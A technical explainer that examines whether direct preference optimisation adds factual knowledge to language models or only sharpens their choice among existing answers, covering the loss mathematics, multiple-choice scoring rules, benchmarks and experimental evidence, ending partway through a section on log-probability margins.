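# Does direct preference optimisation add knowledge to a language model, or only sharpen its choice among answers it already holds?

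## How DPO works and how multiple-choice questions are scored

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, an older procedure, developers first train a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people like, then train the language model to score well on it. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning, and it spread quickly. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, lists Zephyr-β (October 2023), Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models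 that used it or a variant.

If a model scores higher on a test of factual knowledge after DPO, training may have put new facts into the model, or the model may only be picking answers it could already have produced. Rafailov and colleagues had the second possibility in mind when they described the task as selecting desired behaviour from a model's much wider knowledge. Their example was a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want the model to have information about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. This was the purpose of the method, but no term in the training loss enforces it. Telling the two possibilities apart requires knowing what the loss rewards and how a test turns probabilities into marks.

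### Where DPO comes in training

A language model works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Practitioners usually work with the natural logarithm of this product, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities and is measured in nats. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, −0.69 means about one chance in two, and −12 means about six chances in a million.

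In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example questions with good answers, which largely teaches it to respond in question-and-answer form. Preference tuning, which includes DPO, comes next, and recent recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a model that has only been pretrained with one that has gone through the later stages. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continued with "George W. Bush" and then drifted into a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages, completed the sentence with Bush's name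 and his dates in office, and stopped. One easy fact proves little, but although both models gave the correct name, a strict marking program might well fail the first answer and pass the second.

DPO starts with two copies of the supervised fine-tuned model. One is trained further, while the other stays frozen as the reference model against which the loss measures changes. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same choice of reference as the usual practice in RLHF. When no supervised model is available, Rafailov and colleagues first make one by training on the preferred responses alone. This matters for before-and-after comparisons because imitating those responses can teach a model things before DPO starts.

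A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). For example, the prompt might be "What is the capital of Australia?", with "Canberra" as the chosen response and "Sydney" as the rejected one. Many real pairs are less clear-cut. Lambert compares two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, one blunt and one warm. They would make a good preference pair, although neither contains a fact that the other lacks.

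Who wrote the responses also matters. In the original recipe, developers sample both responses from the reference model and ask people which is better, so the pair contains only text the model could already write. Most popular preference datasets are now synthetic, with a strong model rating answers from several other models. Lambert reports that, for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. A chosen response from a larger model could easily contain a fact that the model being trained never had.

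### The objective and its optimum

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. Let $r(x,y)$ be a reward that measures how good response $y$ is for prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model. The aim is a model $\pi$ that maximises, on average over prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

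The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty based on KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

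This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. To prove that $\pi^*$ is optimal, we divide the objective by $\beta$ and change its sign, so the task becomes minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. This average equals $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, we only need to minimise the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

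Suppose the reference model gives Sydney a probability of 0.60, Canberra 0.30 and Melbourne 0.10, and that Canberra has a reward of 1 and the other two 0, with $\beta=1$. Canberra's 0.30 becomes $0.30\times e\approx 0.815$, and dividing by the new total of 1.515 gives probabilities of 0.54 for Canberra, 0.40 for Sydney and 0.07 for Melbourne. Canberra now ranks first, but Sydney is still six times as probable as Melbourne, because the formula doesn't change the ratio between answers with equal rewards.

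The DPO formula sets no limit on how unlikely an answer may have been in the reference model. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that DPO can only reweight what that model already had. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, and DPO multiplies that probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. At $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original paper, a response with a reference probability of one in a million becomes as likely as a response at one in two if its reward is higher by about 1.3. In the preference model that DPO uses, people would choose the first response about 79% of the time with that gap. These figures describe the exact optimum, and real training on a finite set of pairs stops well short of it.

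### From the optimum to the loss

The optimum is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\left[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

They then brought in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired choices, under which the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference of rewards enters, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the two $\log Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a computer can work out. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss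 for one pair, which training averages over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=d_\theta-d_{\text{ref}}.$$

Here $d_\theta$ is the log-probability gap in the model being trained, meaning the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap in the reference model. The difference between the two gaps, $m$, is the preference margin.

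At the first step of training the two models are identical, so $m=0$, $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ for every pair and every $\beta$. This starting loss is the same whether the model ranks Canberra far above Sydney or far below it, so it gives no information about what the model got right before training.

The loss can fall during training while the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −12 and the rejected one −8, a gap of −4. After some training, the values are −11 and −10, a gap of −1. The margin is then $m=3$, and at $\beta=0.1$ the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.3)\approx 0.554$. This is lower than at the start of training, but the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one.

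The gradient, the direction in which the loss changes as the weights $\theta$ change, follows in two steps. The derivative of $-\ln\sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. With $u=\beta m$, the reference terms are constants and drop out, which leaves, for one pair,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\;\sigma(-\beta m)\,\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right].$$

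An optimiser moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. (The original paper's main text has the gradient right, but the derivation in its appendix swaps chosen and rejected inside $\sigma$.) The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ weights each pair. It is 0.5 at the start, rises to 0.88 when $\beta m=-2$, and falls to 0.12 when $\beta m=2$. The largest updates therefore go to pairs whose gap has shifted towards the rejected response relative to the reference model, even if the chosen response is still more probable. Rafailov and colleagues found that raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one without this weighting could make the model degenerate into repeating a single word.

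Because the loss depends only on the difference, both responses can become less probable while the loss falls. If the chosen response in the example goes from −12 to −14 and the rejected one from −8 to −13, the margin is again 3 and the loss again 0.554. Lambert calls this preference displacement, describes it as common in DPO, and says that its practical effect is not well understood. Some researchers have suggested that the lost probability goes to responses that appear in no training pair. In the Australian example, Canberra and Sydney could both lose probability to Melbourne while the loss falls.

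### How a program marks a multiple-choice answer

Fixed options are popular in testing because a program can mechanically check which of the four a model chose. Free-form answers are harder to check. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that one idea can be worded in many ways, and that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Even with fixed options, it is harder to decide what should count as the model's choice, and evaluators use several rules.

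The simplest scoring method compares letters. The prompt gives the question, lists the options as A to D and ends with "Answer:", and the program picks the letter with the highest probability as the next token. However, a letter or label may correspond to more than one token, for instance with and without a leading space. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives an example in which the program adds up the variants, so an option with two variants at 0.25 each beats an option with a single variant at 0.40, although a model that always writes its most probable token would write the one at 0.40.

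A second family of rules scores the text of the answer. In the cloze formulation, as Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) call it in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, the prompt contains only the question, without the answer options, and the program computes the log-probability of each answer as a continuation. Every extra token lowers the log-probability, so short answers have an advantage whether or not they are correct. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, sets out the usual corrections: dividing by the number of tokens, dividing by the number of characters, or using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which subtracts the log-probability that the answer would have without the question. According to *Beyond Metrics* (2024), dividing by tokens gives different scores to two models that assign a text the same probability but split it into different numbers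 of tokens. Some hybrid rules list the options without letters and score the full text of each, while others score the letter and text together as one string.

The third way is to let the model write an answer and search the output for a letter.

These rules can give different results for the same model. One example is the question "What causes the phases of the Moon?", where the correct option is C. The numbers in this example are invented but plausible.

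| Option | Probability of letter | Log-probability of text | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Clouds | 0.09 | −4.8 | −4.80 | −0.80 | 3.2 |
| B. The Earth's shadow | 0.41 | −5.2 | −1.30 | −0.29 | 6.3 |
| C. Our changing view of its sunlit half | 0.38 | −9.4 | −1.34 | −0.26 | 11.6 |
| D. Its own changing glow | 0.12 | −10.4 | −2.60 | −0.50 | 6.6 |
| Selected | B | A | B | C | C |

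The columns show the same model, with no training between them, scored by different rules. The raw text rule picks "Clouds" because it is one token long. The letter rule narrowly picks the popular misconception, and so does the per-token rule. Dividing by the number of characters or correcting for prior probability gives the right answer.

Option C also has a problem that dividing by length does not fix. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) argues that different correct wordings compete for probability, while only one of them appears on the list. A model might spread a lot of probability over "the part of its lit side that we can see" and a dozen other versions, none of which adds to option C's score. The paper proposed PMI as a remedy.

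A written answer could match any column. If the model must write a single letter and always takes the most probable token, it writes B. If it reasons for a sentence or two first, the letter also depends on that reasoning, and the model may well choose C. Scoring a written answer also requires finding the letter in the text, which can fail. Lambert gives a prompt used with MMLU, one of the benchmarks described below, that requires concise reasoning followed by a fixed closing sentence containing the letter. A model that doesn't follow this format can lose the mark even if its answer is correct. He notes that log-probability scoring is more common for models that have only been pretrained, and written answers are more common for models after the later stages.

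Scoring a model by the text of its answer or by the letter can change its result substantially. Biderman and colleagues scored five pretrained models both ways on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge. Mistral-7B got 50.1% with text and 72.4% with letters, and Mixtral-8x7B rose from 56.7% to 81.3%. Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% with text to 25.9% with letters, about chance level. These models are old now, but each was tested with the same weights and questions, so the differences of 14 to 25 points come from the scoring method. Much of Falcon's trouble with letters lay in connecting an answer to its label, so that score alone doesn't show ignorance of school science.

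Newer work supports this. Qian and colleagues ranked six small models, each pretrained on a different Norwegian corpus, under two defensible evaluation set-ups, and the second ranking largely reversed the first, with a rank correlation of −0.6. The set-ups differed in several ways, including how they averaged over tasks, so the scoring rule accounts for only part of that result. They also found that text scoring is more informative for small models, while lettered options become competitive as models grow. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) argues for listing the options wherever possible, partly because this spares evaluators a somewhat arbitrary choice of normalisation, though it accepts text scoring as natural for fill-in-the-gap tasks.

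A comparison of a model before and after DPO therefore has to use the same scoring rule both times. Some rules are closer than others to what DPO trains. The loss uses the summed log-probability of whole responses to a prompt, with no correction for length. A letter score depends on one token in a format that may never have appeared in the preference data, so the score can stay the same while the model's written answers change a great deal. Scoring written answers matches the training most closely, but it is also the most sensitive to changes in format. A model that only learns to end with the required sentence will gain marks for answers it was already giving.

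### Four benchmarks

Four tests recur in the evidence on preference tuning.

- MMLU consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional level, and is the usual measure of broad factual knowledge.
- TruthfulQA consists of questions to which many people would give a false answer because of a common misconception. It has both multiple-choice and written versions. Lambert reports that the developers of Tülu 3 found overlaps between its questions and the prompts in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, so a gain on TruthfulQA after training on UltraFeedback may come partly from having met the questions.
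- ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, nearly all with four options, that simple word-matching methods had failed to answer.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems in words, and is not multiple-choice. The model writes out a solution and a program compares the final number with the correct one, so there are no listed wrong answers against which to measure the right one.

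## What it would mean for training to add knowledge

Deciding whether DPO has taught a model new facts requires a definition of "know". Researchers use the word in at least four senses, and a model can know an answer in one sense but not in another.

### Four senses of knowing an answer

One question that Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Knowing the answer might mean any of these:

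- The model's weights encode the fact, whether or not the model ever states it.
- The model ranks the correct answer above the incorrect ones when a program scores a list of candidates.
- The model states the correct answer when someone asks.
- The correct answer turns up at least once when the model answers the question many times.

Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, so it would usually name the wrong company. Its 1,000 sampled answers included "Volvo", which counted as correct, but not the full name "Volvo Buses". Yet a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations ranked both correct names above every wrong candidate.

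Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by ranking. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible incorrect answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be some way of scoring answers with the model. Then

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\right],$$

which is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Averaging over all the ways of wording the question gives $K$, and a model has perfect knowledge of the fact only if $K=1$. The Volvo question had two correct and four incorrect candidates, so there were eight pairs. Scoring by the probability of the whole answer got three of the eight right, and dividing by length got two. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and reading off the probability of the word "True", got five. The classifier got all eight.

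So whether a model has this kind of knowledge depends on the scoring rule and the list of wrong answers. If the list had contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four rules would have ranked them correctly. Similarly, a model can seem to know a fact on a multiple-choice test with weak wrong options when harder options would show that it is unsure.

The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained the classifier on other questions, so it could not simply have learned the answers. It measured 40% more knowledge on average than any rule based on output probabilities, with 57% more for Gemma but only 14% more for Llama 3 8B. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the classifier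 ranked it first when the researchers added it to the samples by hand.

These are small models from 2024, and a classifier that reads the activations can use information that the model itself may be unable to use when writing. Still, the result matters for judging DPO, because if an answer goes from almost no probability to a high one, the model seems to have gained new knowledge, judging by its outputs, but its weights may have encoded the fact before DPO.

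The last sense, finding the answer among many samples, is the loosest. On average, the models in this study answered 21% of questions correctly when they chose the most probable token at each step, while 1,000 samples contained a correct answer for 44%. Gekhman and colleagues chose relations whose answers are hard to guess, but they still warn that some of the correct samples may be guesses.

On a four-option question, getting the correct answer at least once in many samples doesn't show that a model knows it. A model that picks letters at random will pick the correct one at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-0.75^k$, which is 76% for five attempts, 94% for ten and 99.7% for twenty. Even if a model gives the correct letter a probability of only 5%, it has a more than 99% chance of picking that letter at least once in a hundred attempts.

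Counting how often the correct letter appears is better, but the result on a single question is still weak evidence that the model knows the answer. A model that writes B in nearly every sample whenever it has no idea will be correct on about a quarter of those questions, and on these it will look both consistent and well informed. Guessing can be detected only by averaging over many questions, where it produces a score near 25%.

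### Storage and access

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, split the chance of a correct answer into two factors. For any one fact,

$$\Pr[\text{correct}]=\Pr[\text{stored}]\times\Pr[\text{stated}\mid\text{stored}].$$

The first factor, storage, is the probability that the weights encode the fact. The second, access, is the probability that the model answers correctly if the weights encode it. Access is below 1 because the model may give a wrong or outdated answer, or produce something else. Yamamoto and Kawahara expected continued pretraining (further next-word training on documents) to raise mainly storage and DPO to raise mainly access, and they tested this by experiment.

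The formula also shows why we can't tell from a test score alone whether training added knowledge. Suppose a model stores 60% of the facts in a test and states 70% of those it stores, so it scores 42%. Training could raise the score to 51% by increasing either access to 85% or storage to about 73%, with the other unchanged.

Multiple-choice tests need a further term, because the formula gives no credit for lucky guesses. If the model guesses correctly on a share $g$ of the facts it has not stored, the score becomes

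$$\text{score}=s\,a+(1-s)\,g,$$

where $s$ is storage and $a$ is access. With $s=0.6$, $a=0.7$ and $g=0.25$, the score is 52%. If training then teaches the model to rule out two silly options on every question, $g$ rises to 0.5 and the score to 62%, although neither storage nor access has changed. (One could call the ability to rule out silly options a kind of knowledge, but it isn't knowledge of the answer.)

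Storage is also hard to measure. Yamamoto and Kawahara infer it from the model's own answers. In one of their experiments, about two thirds of these matched the correct answer before DPO. Apart from lucky guesses, this share is a lower limit on how much the model had stored. Results from Gekhman and colleagues suggest the true figure could be higher, because some facts are detectable in a model's activations but never appear in its output.

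### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known claim that later training adds little knowledge. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, meaning fine-tuning on example answers and RLHF, then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

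To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. On 300 new prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. This was impressive for 1,000 examples, but the judges rated whole answers to open-ended requests, which doesn't measure how many facts a model holds.

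Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that such ratings can favour the less accurate model. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the other 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged their answers to the same problems, using the prompt from the original LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84% of the time. They also found that formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification.

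In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They trained the final layer of the pretrained Llama 2 models to imitate the aligned chat versions and left the other layers unchanged. The final layer turns the network's internal state into scores for the next token. On average, this recovered 58% of the chat models' gain on GSM8K and 78% of their gain on TruthfulQA. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 34% to 66%, compared with 68% for the fully aligned model.

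This is fairly good evidence that most of the TruthfulQA gain came from the model choosing differently among things it already represented. The result was different in mathematics, where in one example the altered model set out the steps of a shopping problem correctly but then added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894 instead of 694. However, "superficial" here refers to where the change was made, and the final layer of a model this size contains over a hundred million adjustable numbers, so it had room for some new associations.

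Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that there is no good reason for this kind of test to stop at the final layer. They argue that much of the dispute arose because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They instead measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. When the program may use a pretrained model, its length measures how much information the model still lacks for that score. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many difficult tasks.

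Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the study looked for short ones that work, using compressed prompts, compressed training examples and small sets of extra weights. For Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the GSM8K score to 72.2%, whereas the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without a program. The full sequence of later training had a similar effect. Pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while the version that had gone through later training gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. The paper acknowledges that this may be partly because the later training included GSM8K's own training problems.

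Defining superficiality by program length makes the debate clearer, but a short program could still contain new facts. Recording the correct letter for a four-option question takes two bits, so 4,358 bits could hold the answers to 2,179 such questions in a fixed order. This did not happen on GSM8K, where the test problems differed from the examples in the program. Showing that later training adds little information therefore does not show that it adds no facts.

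The original hypothesis is only the weaker claim. It is qualified with "almost entirely" and describes what developers usually do with fine-tuning data, so it doesn't rule out that a training method like DPO can add a fact.

### The argument that DPO cannot add knowledge

The stronger claim needs a different argument, which starts from the formula for DPO's optimum, where each response keeps its reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. The argument goes like this:

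1. At its optimum, DPO only reweights the responses of the reference model.
2. Reweighting cannot create an answer that had no probability.
3. An answer that the model does not know has no probability.

Therefore DPO cannot give the model an answer that it did not know.

The function that produces a language model's probabilities (the softmax) never outputs zero, even for the names of cities that do not exist. Reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero, but that limit therefore doesn't apply here. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) assumes this property in its theory of DPO and calls it "full support". In practice, rounding or a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens may make an answer impossible to generate. Discarding tokens during generation doesn't affect the training loss, which uses the log-probability of the given response.

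What ignorance usually looks like is probability spread over several answers, or concentrated on a wrong one. Reweighting can fix either.

DPO does only reweight the reference model's responses, but this rules out very little, because any two models that give every response a positive probability are reweightings of each other. If $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are two such models and we define a reward as $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, then multiplying $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives $\pi$. Continued pretraining on a new encyclopaedia also reweights the earlier model in this sense, and the resulting model has clearly learned something. The fact that DPO reweights the reference model therefore doesn't show that it cannot add knowledge.

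Whether the optimum can rank an unlikely answer first depends on $\beta$ and on how consistently the labels favour that answer. Suppose the correct answer is 20 nats behind the model's most likely answer, which makes it about 485 million times less likely. To rank first at the optimum, it needs a reward advantage of more than $20\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ the advantage has to exceed 2, which corresponds to people preferring the correct answer more than about 88% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$ it has to exceed 10, and people would have to prefer the correct answer in all but about one comparison in 22,000. If the labels always favour the correct answer, as they do when they come from an answer key, no finite reward difference fits them perfectly and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

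A typical training run makes only one or a few passes over the data in small steps, so an answer that starts 20 nats behind may still be behind at the end. This is the best practical reason to expect DPO to add few facts, but it depends on the training budget, which a developer can change. The loss itself doesn't stop the process early, because at a margin of 20 and $\beta=0.1$, a pair still has about a quarter of its starting weight in the update. Yamamoto and Kawahara also point out that a model trained for too long can move past the theoretical optimum.

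The argument also leaves out the labels. A preference label comes from outside the model, so it can carry knowledge that the labeller has and the model lacks. Won and colleagues put this in Bayesian terms. The reference model is a prior belief, the target model is the belief after learning new information, and the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, rescaled to sum to one, describes what was learned. They prove that if the preferences encode this information in the right form, DPO's log-ratio reward recovers the target model. The proof also assumes a dataset large enough to cover all responses, and no real dataset is that large.

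They checked the theory on small artificial distributions, where DPO came closer to the target than the other training objectives they compared. However, they made each target by sharpening or flattening the reference distribution, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The experiment therefore supports the mathematics but does not show a model acquiring a new top answer, which a simpler case does show.

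### An invented capital

Orvania is an invented country that appears in none of the model's training text. A multiple-choice question about its capital has four made-up options: Dunvek, Halosi, Mirrat and Peskoda. The reference model gives each a probability of 25%. Someone decides that the capital is Mirrat and writes three preference pairs, each with Mirrat as the chosen response and one of the other names as the rejected response.

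Suppose training raises the preference margin $m$ equally on all three pairs, and the probability stays on these four names. Mirrat is then $e^m$ times as likely as each of the others, so its probability is $e^m/(e^m+3)$.

| Preference margin | Probability of Mirrat | Loss at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 48% | 0.644 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.554 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.474 |

At a margin of 5 the model almost always answers Mirrat, although the loss has fallen by less than a third. Nothing in the reference model favoured Mirrat, and if the labels had favoured Peskoda, the same training would have produced Peskoda with the same confidence. So the information came entirely from the labels. It was two bits, or 1.39 nats, the amount needed to pick one name out of four.

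By the ranking definition and by the everyday test of asking it a question, the model now knows something it didn't know before. Sampling many times would not have revealed the change, because Mirrat would have appeared within a few attempts even before training.

Whether the weights now encode a fact about Orvania is less certain. The model may only have learned to write "Mirrat" after one particular string of words. This is why Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge over all the ways of wording a question. A tester could also ask which country Mirrat is the capital of, or which city an Orvanian ambassador would report to, and the model could easily fail these questions. But models can also fail such tests on facts they learned from documents, so failure would show that the new knowledge is narrow, not that training had merely improved the model's choice among old answers.

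A defender of the reweighting argument might object that the question in the example lists the four names. Without those options, the reference model might give "Mirrat" a probability of one in many millions. The chosen response would then supply the name as well as the label, and training would have to raise the name's probability much further. Training could well stop before the name became the most likely answer. Such an unlikely name would get into the data if the responses came from a stronger model or an answer key, but almost never if developers sampled both responses from the model being trained, as in the original DPO recipe.

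The example also helps in judging a more careful argument from Yamamoto and Kawahara. At the optimum, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is at least as high as for the reference model, whose divergence from itself is zero. It follows that

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{\Delta r}{\beta},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the gain in average reward. They then assume that storage depends only on the model's output probabilities and changes smoothly with them. On that assumption, the change in storage is at most a constant times $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, so a model that stays near its reference keeps roughly what it had stored.

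This reasonably explains why DPO does little damage to existing knowledge, which is what they use it for, but it is much weaker evidence that DPO adds no new knowledge. Learning the capital of Orvania adds at most 1.39 nats of KL divergence on one prompt. Averaged over 1,000 prompts, with the others unchanged, this is about 0.0014 nats, which most people would call negligible. Even if the unknown constant were 1, the bound would allow storage to change by 2.6 percentage points, or 26 facts in 1,000. The assumption is also doubtful, because hidden knowledge of the kind Gekhman and colleagues report doesn't show up in the output probabilities.

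### Comparing trained and untrained facts

DPO can therefore add a fact in principle, but whether it did so in a particular case still has to be tested. Suppose there were 1,000 invented countries instead of one, with preference pairs for 500 of them. After training, the model might answer 98% of the questions about those 500 correctly. It would still score about 25% on the other 500, because the training pairs contained no information about their capitals.

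Suppose a different model had read about all 1,000 countries during pretraining, but often named the largest city instead of the capital, and so scored 60% on both halves. DPO on the first 500 might teach it to name the capital when asked for it. Its score would then rise on both halves, perhaps to 95% and 85%. The pairs contained nothing about the second 500 countries, so the improvement there must come from better use of what the model had already stored.

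This suggests a test for real experiments. Gains on facts absent from the training pairs point to better retrieval or a better answer format. Gains on facts in the pairs may be new knowledge, but the model may have already stored those facts, so a tester would want to know how it did on them before training. If accuracy improves much more on trained facts than on untrained facts of the same difficulty, the extra improvement is the best candidate for new knowledge.

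An experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues illustrates the comparison, though it used supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. The pretrained model answered 8 of the 100 direct questions correctly. They then trained it to reason through questions in steps, using data that contained no information about these events, and its score rose to 32. That training can't have taught the model about the events, so the 24 extra correct answers must come from better formatting, better guessing or retrieval of information it had somehow picked up earlier.

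Next they trained on the events themselves, using the direct questions as prompts. The pretrained model's score on those questions rose from 8 to 65, and the reasoning-trained model's rose from 32 to 81. Training that adds knowledge should produce gains like these, but the models were tested on the same questions they were trained on, so memorising the answers would be enough to produce them too.

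The same experiment shows how the test can give the wrong result. For each event the researchers also wrote a question that needed one more step. The training data included the fact that Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the further question asked for the father of the artist with that song. No training example gave that answer, yet accuracy on these questions rose from 12 to 37 in the pretrained model and from 27 to 55 in the other. The model could combine the new fact with one it already held, the name of the singer's father. A tester who only checked whether each answer appeared in the training data would count these as untrained facts and wrongly credit the gain to retrieval. Some of the gain may also come from the format, since the model was trained to recall the event before answering. The tester therefore has to exclude facts that follow from the trained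 ones, which is difficult when the training data is large and varied.

The other main exception is leakage, where test questions get into the training data and a supposedly untrained fact turns out to be a trained one. Tülu 3, for example, reports an overlap between TruthfulQA and the prompts in UltraFeedback. Searching for identical questions finds only some of the leakage. In one of Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments, 1,228 of 35,276 test questions (3.48%) matched a training question word for word, and removing them changed overall accuracy by at most 0.001. But the remaining test questions asked about the same facts as the training questions in different words, so by the standard of this test they all concern trained facts.

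A model can also learn a habit that raises its test score without adding knowledge. If the chosen responses in the training pairs are usually the longest or the most cautious, the model may learn to prefer long or cautious options. On a test where the correct options share that feature, its score will rise on untrained facts even though it is no better at retrieving them. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, because it would remove the habit along with any new facts. A better control is to rewrite the test so that correct and incorrect options have the same length and tone, and see whether the gain remains.

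## The log-probability margin between correct and incorrect answers

A test score shows which answer a model ranked first, but not by how much. To measure how far training has moved a model's answers, researchers use margins, which are differences between log-probabilities. At least three different quantities are called margins, and one can rise without the others rising.

### Three margins

The answer margin belongs to a test question. It is the log-probability of the correct answer $a$ minus that of the strongest incorrect answer:

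$$M(q)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q)-\max_{\tilde a}\,\log\pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid q).$$

If it is positive, the model picks correctly. The reference model plays no part in it.

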